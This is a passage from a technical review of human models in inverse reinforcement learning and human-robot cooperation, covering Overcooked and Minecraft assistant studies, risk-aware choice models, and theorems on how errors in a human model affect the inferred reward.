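Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in five kitchens with one kind of robot. The robot trained with the cloned human scored higher than the robots trained by self-play and population-based training in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of those two in the other kitchens. Its overall advantage was significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). This analysis left out 41 games, many because the person was obstructing or watching the robot instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play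 was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

The differences were smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned the robots' quirks. In Cramped Room, for instance, the robots trained without human data kept trying to take the same path to the serving counter even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. A poor human model may therefore hurt performance less when the person can adapt, though the person then does some of the coordinating that the robot should do.

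Here too, the more accurate model produced the better partner. The cloned human predicted the 60 players much better than the policies from self-play or population-based training. Carroll and colleagues also think their robot did less well in two of the kitchens because the clone was a poor model of people there.

They consider another explanation: the clone behaves more randomly than a trained robot and so prepares its partner for more situations. They find this unlikely because population-based training, which should also make a robot adaptable, did not help. But their populations contained only three robots, and Laidlaw and Dragan's later results with varied policies make the explanation more plausible.

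A robot can also be a bad partner if it relies completely on a model that is only roughly right. In another simulation, Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program the simulated cook's exact policy, and the pair did well. When they gave it a clone made from different recordings, the pair did much worse. To keep the planning manageable, they had made both players always take their most probable action, so a wrong prediction could trap the pair in a loop for the rest of the game.

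### People who avoid risk

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, tested a more specific bias. They asked people to stack cups with a robot arm and choose between two towers. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so its expected reward was 21. Boltzmann rationality therefore predicts that people will choose the stable tower at most 50% of the time, whatever β is.

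Kwon and colleagues' alternative was cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics. It replaces a gain R with R^a and a loss of size L with −λL^b. When a and b are below 1, differences between large amounts seem smaller than equal differences between small ones. A λ above 1 represents loss aversion. The model also distorts each probability p:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

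When c is somewhat below 1, this makes small probabilities seem larger and large ones seem smaller. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using the distorted rewards and probabilities.

If a = 0.5 and the person judges probabilities correctly, the stable tower is worth √20, or about 4.5, and the unstable one is worth 0.2 × √105, or about 2.0. With β = 0.45, the model predicts that the person will choose the stable tower 75% of the time.

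In an online survey of 50 people, most chose the stable tower. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to these choices, then measured each model's error by the logarithm of the KL divergence between its predictions and the choices, where lower is better. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the Boltzmann model −1.3. The Boltzmann model therefore can't describe these people. But a model with several adjustable parameters can easily match one percentage, so the risk-aware model's score doesn't show how well it would predict other people's choices.

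An earlier survey in the same study helps show when the difference matters. Thirty people decided whether to drive through a traffic light that might turn red. When the chance of red was 95%, stopping was the best choice and the models fitted equally well. When the chance was 5%, driving on was better, but most people still stopped, which only the risk-aware model could explain. In other questions, where one option was much better, people chose it 93% of the time.

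Ten people then built towers with the real robot, which tried to pick up the cups that its partner would not need. The people built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The Boltzmann model predicted the unstable tower, so the robot using it often reached for the same cup as the person. With the risk-aware model, the teams finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance (both p < 0.05). People also rated working with the risk-aware robot as more efficient, but their preference for it was not quite statistically significant.

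The robot was again a better partner with the more accurate model, but this comparison involves only two models and one decision. To avoid the person's cups, the robot only needed to know which tower was more likely. A program that always expected the stable tower would have worked just as well, despite being wrong a quarter of the time.

### When the reward is unknown

Laidlaw and Dragan also expected the BPD to improve reward inference. They argue that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour alone. They left the idea for later work, and no published test seems to have followed.

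In the commuter example, a different human model might change how sure the program is about which route the commuter prefers. Suppose the program starts by giving equal probability to "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1". After four days on route A, ordinary Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 makes it 98% sure that A is better. With the three policies from the table, the BPD makes it only 72% sure. More days on route A would never raise this above 73%, because repeating a habit adds little evidence about how the habit began.

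The BPD's caution is useful if the commuter picked a route once and stuck to it, but it means ignoring good evidence if the commuter reconsiders every morning. The prediction experiments suggest that people are consistent, but they don't show which of these is true, because someone who reconsiders every morning and likes route A will be consistent too.

The cup-stacking result is similarly ambiguous. People may choose the stable tower because they misjudge the gamble, or because they dislike seeing a tower fall. A robot must distinguish these cases if it has to decide which tower to build for them, but not if it only has to keep out of their way.

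Even in Overcooked, the score may leave out something the person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version with both onions and tomatoes, and a person who prefers to cook with tomatoes. A robot that had practised with a pool of other robots ignored this preference and added onions to the person's soups, which made the soups worthless. Its practice partners had followed different strategies, but none of them had preferred tomatoes.

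### Helping to build an unknown house

In an assistance game, a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows at the start. The robot has to work out the goal while it helps, so it uses its human model both to predict the person's next action and to interpret the last one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's belief about the goal depends on the person's whole policy, because the policy determines how likely each action is under each possible goal.

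*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared eight human models in a game of this kind. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals.

The researchers trained a separate assistant with each human model. The assistant's network learns to predict the finished house and the person's next action. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to simulate the results of possible actions before choosing one. The assistant learns from games with a person simulated by the human model, so that model determines how the assistant interprets a real person's actions.

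The eight human models belong to three families. Two models use only the reward, and one of these approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three use behaviour cloning, based on 18 recordings of five people. The other three use piKL, which starts with a cloned policy and searches for actions that earn more reward without departing too far from it. The table shows both reward-based models and the most accurate model from each of the other two families. The log loss figures are for people building alone.

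| Human model | Log loss | Share of the house finished in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only, with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The Boltzmann model did very badly. The game has about 20,000 possible actions, so a model that gave them all the same probability would have a log loss of about 9.9. Most of those actions are impossible at any given moment, so ruling them out would lower the loss.

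Laidlaw and colleagues then tested each assistant with the other human models. The two reward-based models, which were the worst predictors, also produced the worst assistants. Among the more accurate models, behaviour cloning had the lowest log loss, but the piKL models produced the best assistants, which completed more of the house and saved the simulated person more work.

The last column of the table suggests why. A cloned builder predicts single actions well, but its small errors accumulate, and it finishes only half as much of the house as real people do. An assistant that practises with it sees too little of how people make progress. The piKL builder predicts individual actions slightly less well but works at nearly a human pace. Laidlaw and colleagues chose this balance deliberately. When they kept piKL closer to the cloned policy, its predictions improved (log loss fell from 1.98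 to 1.91), but the share of the house it finished in 10 minutes dropped from 75% to 65%.

The training method matters too. With the same cloned builder, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm produced an assistant that built at most 7% of the house, while Laidlaw and colleagues' method produced one that built 27%. Researchers who had tried only the standard algorithm might have wrongly blamed the human model for the assistant's poor performance.

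All the comparisons between human models used simulated people. In a study with 16 real people, Laidlaw and colleagues tested only one assistant, the one trained with the piKL model in the table. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with it than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed other incorrect blocks itself.

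This shows that a robot with a good human model can help real people with a goal it doesn't know, but it doesn't show that the piKL model helps them more than behaviour cloning does. The study measured how much the assistant helped people, not how accurately it inferred their goal. An assistant can be useful while still unsure about much of the house, because it can dig the foundations knowing very little about what will be built on them.

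## Does reward error shrink steadily as the human model improves?

The house-building study compared human models by how well they prepared an assistant, and did not measure the inferred reward. In 2022, Hong and colleagues asked whether the inferred reward must get closer to the true one as the human model gets closer to how the person actually chooses. No human model will be perfect, so if a small modelling mistake could make the inferred reward badly wrong, improving the model would be of little use.

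They proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The encouraging theorem gives an upper bound on the reward error that falls as the human model improves, but the error itself can still rise as long as it stays below that bound.

### Two ways to measure a wrong model

Both theorems need a number for how far the assumed policy π̃ is from the person's policy π*. In a single state, that number is the KL divergence

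D(s) = Σ_a π*(a | s) ln( π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s) )

with both policies calculated for the same reward. Suppose a person picks each of two options half the time. If the model predicts 60% and 40%, D is 0.02. If it predicts 90% and 10%, D is 0.51.

Hong and colleagues combine these state-by-state gaps in two ways. The worst-case policy divergence is the largest gap in any state. The weighted policy divergence is the average gap, weighted by how often the person visits each state. If a model is perfect except at one junction, where D is 2, and the person makes 1% of their decisions there, the worst-case divergence is 2 and the weighted divergence is 0.02.

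A guarantee that requires only a small weighted divergence is more useful, because it still applies when the model is badly wrong in states the person rarely visits. A small worst-case divergence means the model is nearly right everywhere, so a negative result that holds even then is more worrying.

### How a nearly correct model can fail

The negative theorem shows that the inferred reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, however small the worst-case divergence between the assumed human model and the true one. Hong and colleagues explain this with a one-action bandit, a task that ends after the person takes a single action.

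A heater whose dial has 1,000 positions shows how this can happen in such a task. Someone who likes warmth picks from the upper half 90% of the time, and someone who likes the cold picks from the lower half 90% of the time. Neither prefers any position within a half. The program sees one choice, position 731. A warmth-lover picks that position with probability 0.0018 and a cold-lover with probability 0.0002, so a program with the correct model favours warmth by 9 to 1.

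If the model instead gives a cold-lover an extra 1% chance of choosing exactly position 731, the probability for a cold-lover rises to about 0.010. The program then favours cold by almost 6 to 1, even though the worst-case divergence is only 0.009. On a dial with a million positions, an extra chance of 0.001% would cause the same mistake, with a divergence of about 0.00001. The program makes this mistake however different the two rewards are, so the reward error can be as large as the range of possible rewards.

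The heater example works only because the model is wrong about the position that the person happens to choose. If the same person later picks position 618, the flawed model correctly treats that choice as 9 to 1 evidence for warmth, and the overall odds return to 1.6 to 1 in favour of warmth. Hong and colleagues rightly call the biases in their theorem adversarial. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on divergence alone, but it doesn't show that ordinary modelling mistakes have the same effect.

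### A condition that limits the damage

The positive theorem adds a condition on the model. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter. If the curve is a hill that bends downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c, the log-probability is strongly concave. This is the log-concavity condition, and it implies that

expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × weighted policy divergence

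where θ* is the true reward's parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. With c = 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows an expected squared error of 0.04, or a root-mean-square error of 0.2.

The reasoning is short if the program has unlimited data:

1. The program chooses θ̃ because it fits the person's behaviour best, so θ* fits no better.
2. No model can fit the behaviour better than the person's own policy does, and at θ* the assumed model falls short of that policy by exactly the weighted divergence. The fit at θ̃ can therefore be better than the fit at θ* by at most that divergence.
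3. Because the hill bends by at least c, moving a distance d from its peak lowers the fit by at least (c/2)d². The distance between θ̃ and θ* is therefore at most √(2 × divergence / c).

The square root matters in practice. To halve the guaranteed error, a researcher has to cut the divergence to a quarter.

The ceiling can be very close to the actual error. Suppose A and B are equally good, so the person picks each half the time, but the program's model includes a bias towards A that the person doesn't have and predicts 60% for A when the rewards are equal. To explain why the person picks A only half the time, the program infers that A is worse than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The divergence is 0.02 and c is about 0.24 over the relevant range, so the theorem's ceiling is also 0.41.

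The theorem gives much weaker protection when c is small. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, the bend in the curve is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. The bend is largest when the options are evenly matched and almost disappears when one is much better, because changing the reward difference then hardly changes the choice probabilities. With β = 1 and a reward difference between −1 and 1, c is 0.20 and the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If the difference can be as large as 5, c is 0.0066 and the multiplier is about 300. Even for the narrower range, no value of β raises c above 0.44, so the c = 1 case is generous.

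### Does the condition hold?

Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which log-concavity fails, but do not determine how often it holds in realistic tasks. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is "rather opaque" and mostly unexamined.

Planning ahead can break this concavity. Suppose turning left at a junction leads to a second choice, between a café worth θ and a bench worth 0, while turning right leads to a shop worth 0.5. A person who follows the action-level Boltzmann model with β = 1 and no discounting values the left turn at θ or 0, whichever is larger. The logarithm of the probability of turning left is −0.97 if θ is −1, −0.97 if θ is 0 and −0.47 if θ is 1. This curve isn't concave, because the middle value is below the average of the other two, which is −0.72. The curve is also flat below zero, so an observer can't tell from the turn at the junction whether the café is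 slightly bad or terrible.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a partial answer for the maximum causal entropy model. It proves that fitting this model by maximum likelihood is in general a nonconvex problem when the environment is random, so the likelihood may have several separate peaks. The nonconvexity arises because the frequencies of chance events in a finite record won't exactly match their true probabilities, so it disappears when the environment has no randomness or the record is unlimited. Min-max IRL, another way of fitting the same model, is always convex. It selects the reward under which the recorded behaviour comes closest to the best possible.

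Their result helps with the log-concavity condition but covers only half of it. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the average fit is concave for this model, but it may still be flat in some directions. For example, if every fast road in the record is also noisy, drivers' choices may not reveal how much they care about speed and how much about noise. Then c is 0 and the theorem gives no upper bound on the reward error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give flat directions little weight in their measure of error, which makes sense for imitation but less so for a robot that will encounter a fast, quiet road.

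They also show that with n recorded trips, the squared error under their measure shrinks in proportion to 1/n, even when the model is wrong. But this error is measured from the best-fitting reward, which may not be the true one. In the example with the false bias towards A, a program given a million choices would infer with high confidence that A is worse by 0.41.

### False dynamics and wrong discount factors

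A researcher rarely knows the divergence between a model and a person, but may have some idea of how wrong the person's beliefs are or how impatient the person is. Hong and colleagues therefore derive two corollaries. One bounds the reward error when the person has false beliefs about the environment's dynamics, and the other bounds it when the person's discount factor differs from the assumed one.

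The corollaries give much looser bounds than the theorem. For a task with four actions, a maximum reward of 1, γ = 0.9, a dynamics error of 0.1 and c = 1, the bound on the expected squared error is 80. That allows a root-mean-square error of about 9 in a task where no reward is above 1, so the bound excludes nothing. The bound is proportional to the dynamics error, which would have to be about 0.001 for the bound to fall to 1.

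Actual errors can be far smaller than the corollary's bound. In the example of the robot arm with two buttons, a person might think each button works as labelled 95% of the time, when it always does. The two probabilities in this belief are each wrong by 0.05, for a total of 0.1. If the person values the left cup by 1 more than the right one, they act as if the difference were 0.9. A program that assumes their beliefs are correct then infers 0.9, a squared error of 0.01. This task has only one step, and mistakes about dynamics can accumulate over several steps, but the corollary has to cover the worst case at every step at once.

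Discount errors accumulate too. Suppose the person's discount factor γ is 0.89 and the program assumes 0.90. The inferred value is about 1% too low for a reward one step away, but 43% too low for a reward 50 steps away, because the error compounds at every step. The distance to the important rewards is therefore more informative than the general bound about whether a discount error matters.

### Experiments with simulated and real behaviour

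Because the bounds can be loose, Hong and colleagues also measured the errors directly. They began with three gridworlds and simulated people who were myopic or had false beliefs about the environment's dynamics. They varied the strength of each bias to change the distance between the person's policy and the assumed one, then compared this distance with the squared error in the inferred reward.

The next experiments used a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls. Some simulated players had false beliefs about the game's dynamics. Others were only half-trained, which is useful because their mistakes don't follow from any single psychological bias. In the last experiment, the simulated player was a policy cloned from ten real people.

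For the human data, the researchers needed a series of models at different distances from the clone. They made this series by interpolating between a starting model and the cloned policy, with a number α setting the proportion of each. The series ran from the starting model alone to the clone itself.

The results agreed with the positive theorem. Human models closer to the demonstrator's policy generally led to smaller reward errors, and the adversarial failures from the negative theorem didn't dominate. This is encouraging because the experiments didn't rely on a proof of log-concavity for the game. The results suggest that, at least in these tasks, ordinary modeling errors don't line up with the data in the way the heater example requires.

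### Why the error need not fall at every step

Neither the theorem nor the experiments support the conclusion that every improvement in a human model will improve the inferred reward.

Suppose a person makes two kinds of choice equally often. The first is between A and B, which are equally good, and they choose each half the time. The second is whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. The side doesn't affect the reward, but they go left 90% of the time out of habit. A researcher starts with a model that is right about A and B but predicts 50% for each side of the obstacle. The researcher then switches to a model that predicts the habit perfectly but wrongly assumes the bias towards A from the earlier example.

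| | First model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence for the choice between A and B | 0 | 0.02 |
| Divergence for the side of the obstacle | 0.37 | 0 |
| Weighted policy divergence | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Largest error the theorem allows | 1.8 | 0.41 |
| Actual reward error | 0 | 0.41 |

The new model is much closer to the person by the weighted measure, and the upper bound on the reward error falls by three-quarters. But the actual error rises from zero to the new bound, because the new model's small mistake is about the only choice that reveals anything about the reward. The first model's mistake was larger but caused no error, since it was about a choice that reveals nothing about the reward.

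Interpolation can't reveal a problem like this. Each step adds more of the demonstrator's own policy to the model, so the last model is correct by construction and the reward error must end at zero, provided that the behaviour identifies the reward. In the simplest case, the error falls steadily. Blending the model that has the false bias towards A half and half with the demonstrator's true policy lowers its prediction from 60% to 55%, cuts the divergence to a quarter, and halves the reward error to about 0.20.

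Simulations that weaken a single bias have a similar limitation. As the bias weakens, the simulated person behaves more like the unbiased model, so these simulations also move towards the case where the model is correct.

Researchers improving a human model don't have such a path to follow. They may have to choose between a model with limited planning and one with false beliefs, each wrong in a different way, and they can't add a known fraction of the truth to either. A more demanding test would give a program several models from the psychological literature, rank them by divergence from the cloned players, and check whether the ranking by reward error is the same. The two rankings could agree well on average and still disagree about the pair a researcher has to choose between.

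The reward in these experiments was also unusually easy to infer. It had one unknown parameter, and Hong and colleagues assumed that one value of it fits the behaviour best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems. An error in the human model can only push a single parameter up or down, but it can distort a reward with hundreds of parameters in many more ways. More parameters also mean more directions, and c can be no larger than the bend in the flattest one.

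### Large biases and small ones

Chan and colleagues found that assuming Boltzmann rationality could be worse than making no inference. This is compatible with the positive theorem because the biases they studied can produce very large divergences.

The theorem gives no useful bound for the person who plans 3 steps ahead. They always take the near reward of 1, but a Boltzmann program with β = 1 gives that choice a probability of only 5.8% if the far reward is 4. The divergence is therefore ln(1/0.058), or 2.8, about 140 times the divergence in the example with the false bias towards A. If the far reward can be anything from 0.5 to 4, c is about 0.05, and the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 11. The error in this task can't exceed 3.5 anyway.

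*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Chan and colleagues' study as evidence that wrong models cause large errors and that the errors can shrink when the models improve. Consistent with this, Chan and colleagues found that a roughly correct model of a bias often beats the Boltzmann model. Such a model may still be wrong enough to affect a more sensitive inference, but it removes most of a very large divergence.

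The two studies also measure different things. Chan and colleagues used log loss, which ignores how close a wrong reward is to the right one. Suppose the program with the false bias towards A starts by giving equal probability to just two possibilities, "A and B are equal" and "A is worse by 0.41". Each choice favours the false answer by 0.02 on average. After 500 choices, the log loss is about 10, up from 0.69 at the start, although the inferred reward is wrong by only 0.41. A small divergence therefore keeps the inferred reward close to the true one, but the program can still become confident in a slightly wrong reward.

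### Theorems against small errors

The main challenge to the positive theorem came in 2024, when Skalse and Abate proved that common human models can't guarantee accurate inference even when the models' errors are arbitrarily small. Their result seems to contradict the theorem mostly because the two differ in which rewards the program may consider and how to measure the distance between them.

One of their theorems concerns small changes in the observed policy. With β = 1, someone who prefers A by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.01 picks A 49.75% of the time. If the human model is off by half a percentage point, the program can therefore infer the reverse of the true preference. The squared error is then only 0.0004, but the STARC distance is 1, the largest possible, because the order of A and B is wrong.

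Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards close to zero are not very worrying in themselves, but they prove that requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't solve the problem. A large reward may consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which cancels out, leaving only a tiny part that affects decisions. The harm still depends on how the reward is used. A robot that picks B when A is better by 0.01 loses 0.01, which matters only if nothing larger is at stake.

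Their theorem about discounting is more troubling. It applies to any human model whose behaviour doesn't change under potential shaping, which includes all three standard models. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no such model can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5.

The proof uses large rewards that cancel. Suppose a person can go straight to a place worth 1 or take a detour in two stages. The first stage is worth 0.5 to them, the second is worth nothing, and their γ is 0.89. A program that assumes 0.90 can work out from their choices that the whole detour is worth 0.5. It will accept any pair of rewards for which

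first stage + 0.90 × second stage = 0.5

The true pair, 0.5 and 0, satisfies this, but so does 90.5 and −100. With the person's real discount factor, the second pair makes the detour worth 90.5 − 89 = 1.5, which is more than the direct route. The program could therefore return a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly but reverses the person's preference.

If every reward had to lie between −1 and 1, the pair 90.5 and −100 would be impossible. The wrong discount factor could then change the value of the detour by at most 0.01. Hong and colleagues studied rewards with a single adjustable number, so large rewards could not cancel each other, and the error in the inferred reward stayed in proportion to the error in the human model.

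Mistakes about dynamics lead to the same kind of failure. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which someone who tries to move right goes right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Moving right earns an average of 1 if each outcome has a reward of 1, but also if going straight right has a reward of −1 and each diagonal has a reward of 2. Without slipping, moving right would earn 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. A program that is wrong about how slippery the person's world is may be unable to tell which reward the person has.

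Skalse and Abate conclude that researchers should be cautious when using IRL to learn what people value, and should examine the inferred rewards carefully. They note that their definition of robustness covers the worst case, so a single pair of badly confused rewards violates it even if inference works well for most rewards. Excluding strange rewards could restore a guarantee, but only if the true reward isn't one of them. They also suggest asking how likely a large error is when the true reward comes from a known distribution.

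Restricting the reward is easy to defend when someone has designed the task, as in Lunar Lander, where the researchers knew that the only unknown was the position of the pad. It is harder to defend for a person's preferences. A commuter might hate one stretch of a route and love the next, and a program limited to mild rewards would rule this out before seeing any behaviour.

### Learning from comparisons in a partly hidden world

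*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that robustness results for IRL have similar implications for programs that learn from people's comparisons instead of their actions.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derive an error bound for a program that can't see the full state of the world. In a conversation, for instance, the program sees a user's words but not their mood. It estimates the hidden state with a learned model of how states change and what observations they produce. It then infers the reward from people's choices between recorded episodes, assuming the Boltzmann formula for two options.

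Their bound splits the error into three parts. The first shrinks as people make more comparisons, the second comes from the imperfect model of the world, and the third comes from a correction that keeps the estimate stable when the data contain little information about some features. As in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, more data alone can't remove the error that comes from a wrong model.

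The bound is an extension to a different source of error, since the mistake here is in the program's model of the world and not in its model of the person. It also requires the world to forget its past quickly, or else errors in the estimated state could build up from one step to the next. The condition is

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

where κ_P is the smallest overlap between the places that one action can lead to from two different states, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observations that two states can produce. Both run from 0 to 1. If κ_Φ is 0.5, κ_P must be above 0.6, so the same action must lead to much the same places wherever it starts. A robot arm that moves reliably doesn't meet this condition, because moving up from two different positions takes it to two different places, and κ_P is then 0.

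## Can a model predict people better and still infer a worse reward?

Researchers who can't observe a person's true reward often choose the human model that best predicts behaviour. That makes sense only if the model that predicts better also infers the reward more accurately, which isn't always the case.

Suppose people can have 1 unit of reward now or a prize one step later, and half choose each. A program has to infer b, the prize's value to them. The even split means that both options have the same value, so γ × b = 1, where γ is the discount factor. The program infers that b is 1.11 if it assumes γ = 0.9, and 2 if it assumes γ = 0.5. Both models predict the even split perfectly, and more records of the same choice would never help to distinguish them.

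Now a robot must immediately give someone either this prize or another one worth 1.5. It should choose the other prize if b is 1.11 and this prize if b is 2. A robot that assumes the wrong γ makes the wrong choice, even though its model fits the data as well as any model could.

When two models are tied like this, an unrelated improvement can decide which one predicts better. Suppose the true γ is 0.5, but the researcher who assumed 0.9 noticed that people press the left-hand button slightly too often and added this habit to the model. That model predicts people better than the other one but still infers the worse reward.

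### Choices that would separate the two models

New choices can break the tie if the two models predict them differently. The table assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The last column gives roughly how many choices a program would need, on average, to favour the correct model by 20 to 1.

| New choice | Share choosing b if γ = 0.9 | Share choosing b if γ = 0.5 | Choices needed |
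|---|---|---|---|
| b after two steps, or 1 after one step | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| b after two steps, or 1 now | 48% | 38% | 150 |
| b now, or 1 now | 53% | 73% | 35 |
| b now, or a prize worth 1.5 now | 40% | 62% | 30 |

Delaying both options by the same amount reveals nothing, because exponential discounting shrinks both values by the same factor. Removing the delay is much more informative than lengthening it.

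If the program doesn't know β, the choice between b and 1 with no delay no longer separates the models. A person with γ = 0.9 and β = 9 would choose b 73% of the time, exactly as often as a person with γ = 0.5 and β = 1. A choice between b and the prize worth 1.5 still separates them, since the first person would choose b only 3% of the time and the second 62%. But the researcher can use that test only if they know what the other prize is worth.

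### Rewards and planners that fit equally well

The trouble with the prize came from inferring the reward together with one number describing how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a program that makes no assumptions about planning. They published their simplest result, mentioned in an earlier section, at a conference in 2018.

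They represent a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward with scores between −1 and 1, and p is a planner, which turns any reward into a policy. They assume that the program already knows the person's policy π, so it can predict every action. A pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Their first theorem has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
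- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward R such that p(R) = π.

So predicting a person perfectly doesn't rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy a robot follows, some reward makes its regret at least half the largest possible. For a single choice between two options, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A robot can limit its regret to 1 by tossing a coin, and watching the person can't give it a better guarantee.

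Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. By this measure, some absurd explanations do very well:

- The person always follows π whatever they want, and their reward is zero everywhere.
- The person takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and that reward is 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for everything else.
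- The person takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and that reward is −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for everything else.

Any compatible pair produces the policy through one short calculation, p(R), so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair is the policy plus a few lines of code, so its complexity is close to the minimum. A realistic description of someone's goals and biases is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for every realistic pair, there is another of similar complexity with exactly the opposite reward.

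The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic pair has the shortest possible description, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call these results semi-formal. But a language that favours the realistic pair would have to contain an assumption about people, which supports their main point.

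Observing people in more places eliminates some of the absurd pairs. For instance, a reward of 1 for every recorded action gives no prediction for a street the person has never visited. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward is harder to rule out. Let −p be the planner that applies p to the negative of its reward. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) in every environment. In the prize example, one person might value the unit at 1 and the prize at 2 and have β = 1. Another might value them at −1 and −2 and have β = −1, so they tend to choose what they like less. The two people would always make the same choices, but a robot should do opposite things for them.

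The second person is implausible, and ordinary IRL excludes them by requiring β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a requirement a normative assumption, meaning one about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't justify. Tasks with assigned goals need one too, because the researcher has to assume that the person adopted the goal. The theorem shows that predictive accuracy can't replace these assumptions, but it doesn't show which ones are reasonable.

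### Wrong models that do no harm

A researcher who has settled on one rationality model needs to know which mistakes in it matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* answers this for the standard models. Let f be the assumed model and g the one that the person really follows, each a function from rewards to policies. If the true reward is R*, the program observes the policy g(R*). With unlimited data, it returns a reward R_h for which

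f(R_h) = g(R*)

This equation means that the wrong model reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. Every error in this theory is therefore an error in the reward inferred by a model that predicts behaviour perfectly in the recorded environment.

The paper defines f as robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
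3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g give different policies for at least one reward.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The paper proves that two rewards meet the stricter definition if and only if they differ only in ways that STARC ignores: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that average out over an action's random outcomes.

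The table shows how the person may differ from each assumed model without spoiling the result.

| Assumed model | To recover the optimal policies | To recover the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | The person gives every action some probability, and the optimal actions the highest | The person is Boltzmann-rational with a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The person follows the same model with a different weight on randomness |
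| Optimal | No difference allowed | No difference allowed |

Suppose options A, B and C are worth 4, 2 and 0. A person chooses the best available option 60% of the time and each of the others 20%, however much the options differ in value. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 reproduces these choices exactly by inferring that B and C are equally good and that A is better than either by ln 3, or about 1.1. A robot using these inferred rewards will correctly choose A, but if A becomes unavailable, it will have no basis for choosing B over C.

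Someone who plans only a few steps ahead doesn't meet the condition for recovering the optimal policies, because they may most often choose a small nearby reward even when a distant one is much better.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even if the inferred reward only has to give the right optimal policies. For discount factors, this applies to any model that predicts the same behaviour before and after potential shaping, except in environments where no action affects what happens next. For transition probabilities, it applies to any model whose predicted behaviour stays the same when rewards are redistributed among an action's possible outcomes without changing the expected reward.

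The 2022 paper suggested that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to nearly correct policies. Skalse and Abate returned to the question in 2024 with a more precise definition. They replaced "equivalent" in the first two conditions with "at most ε apart" and called a model that meets them ε-robust. They showed, as the previous section described, that a model with even a tiny error in the discount factor is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

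Their general theorem describes exactly which errors are tolerable. It assumes that rewards that lead to the same behaviour under f are at distance zero from each other. Then f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if and only if g differs from f and

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R

where t is some function that moves each reward by at most ε. In words, the person must behave exactly as the assumed model would if their reward were slightly different. In the prize example, someone with γ = 0.5 and a prize worth 2 behaves like someone with γ = 0.9 and a prize worth 1.11. This difference is harmless if the robot only has to choose between the prize and something worth 1, but not if it could also offer something worth 1.5.

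The previous section also gave an example in which a tiny change in behaviour reversed the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that a rationality model rules this out only if rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart, where δ is the size of the change in behaviour. No continuous rationality model, including the Boltzmann model, meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0 when the distance between rewards is measured with a STARC metric.

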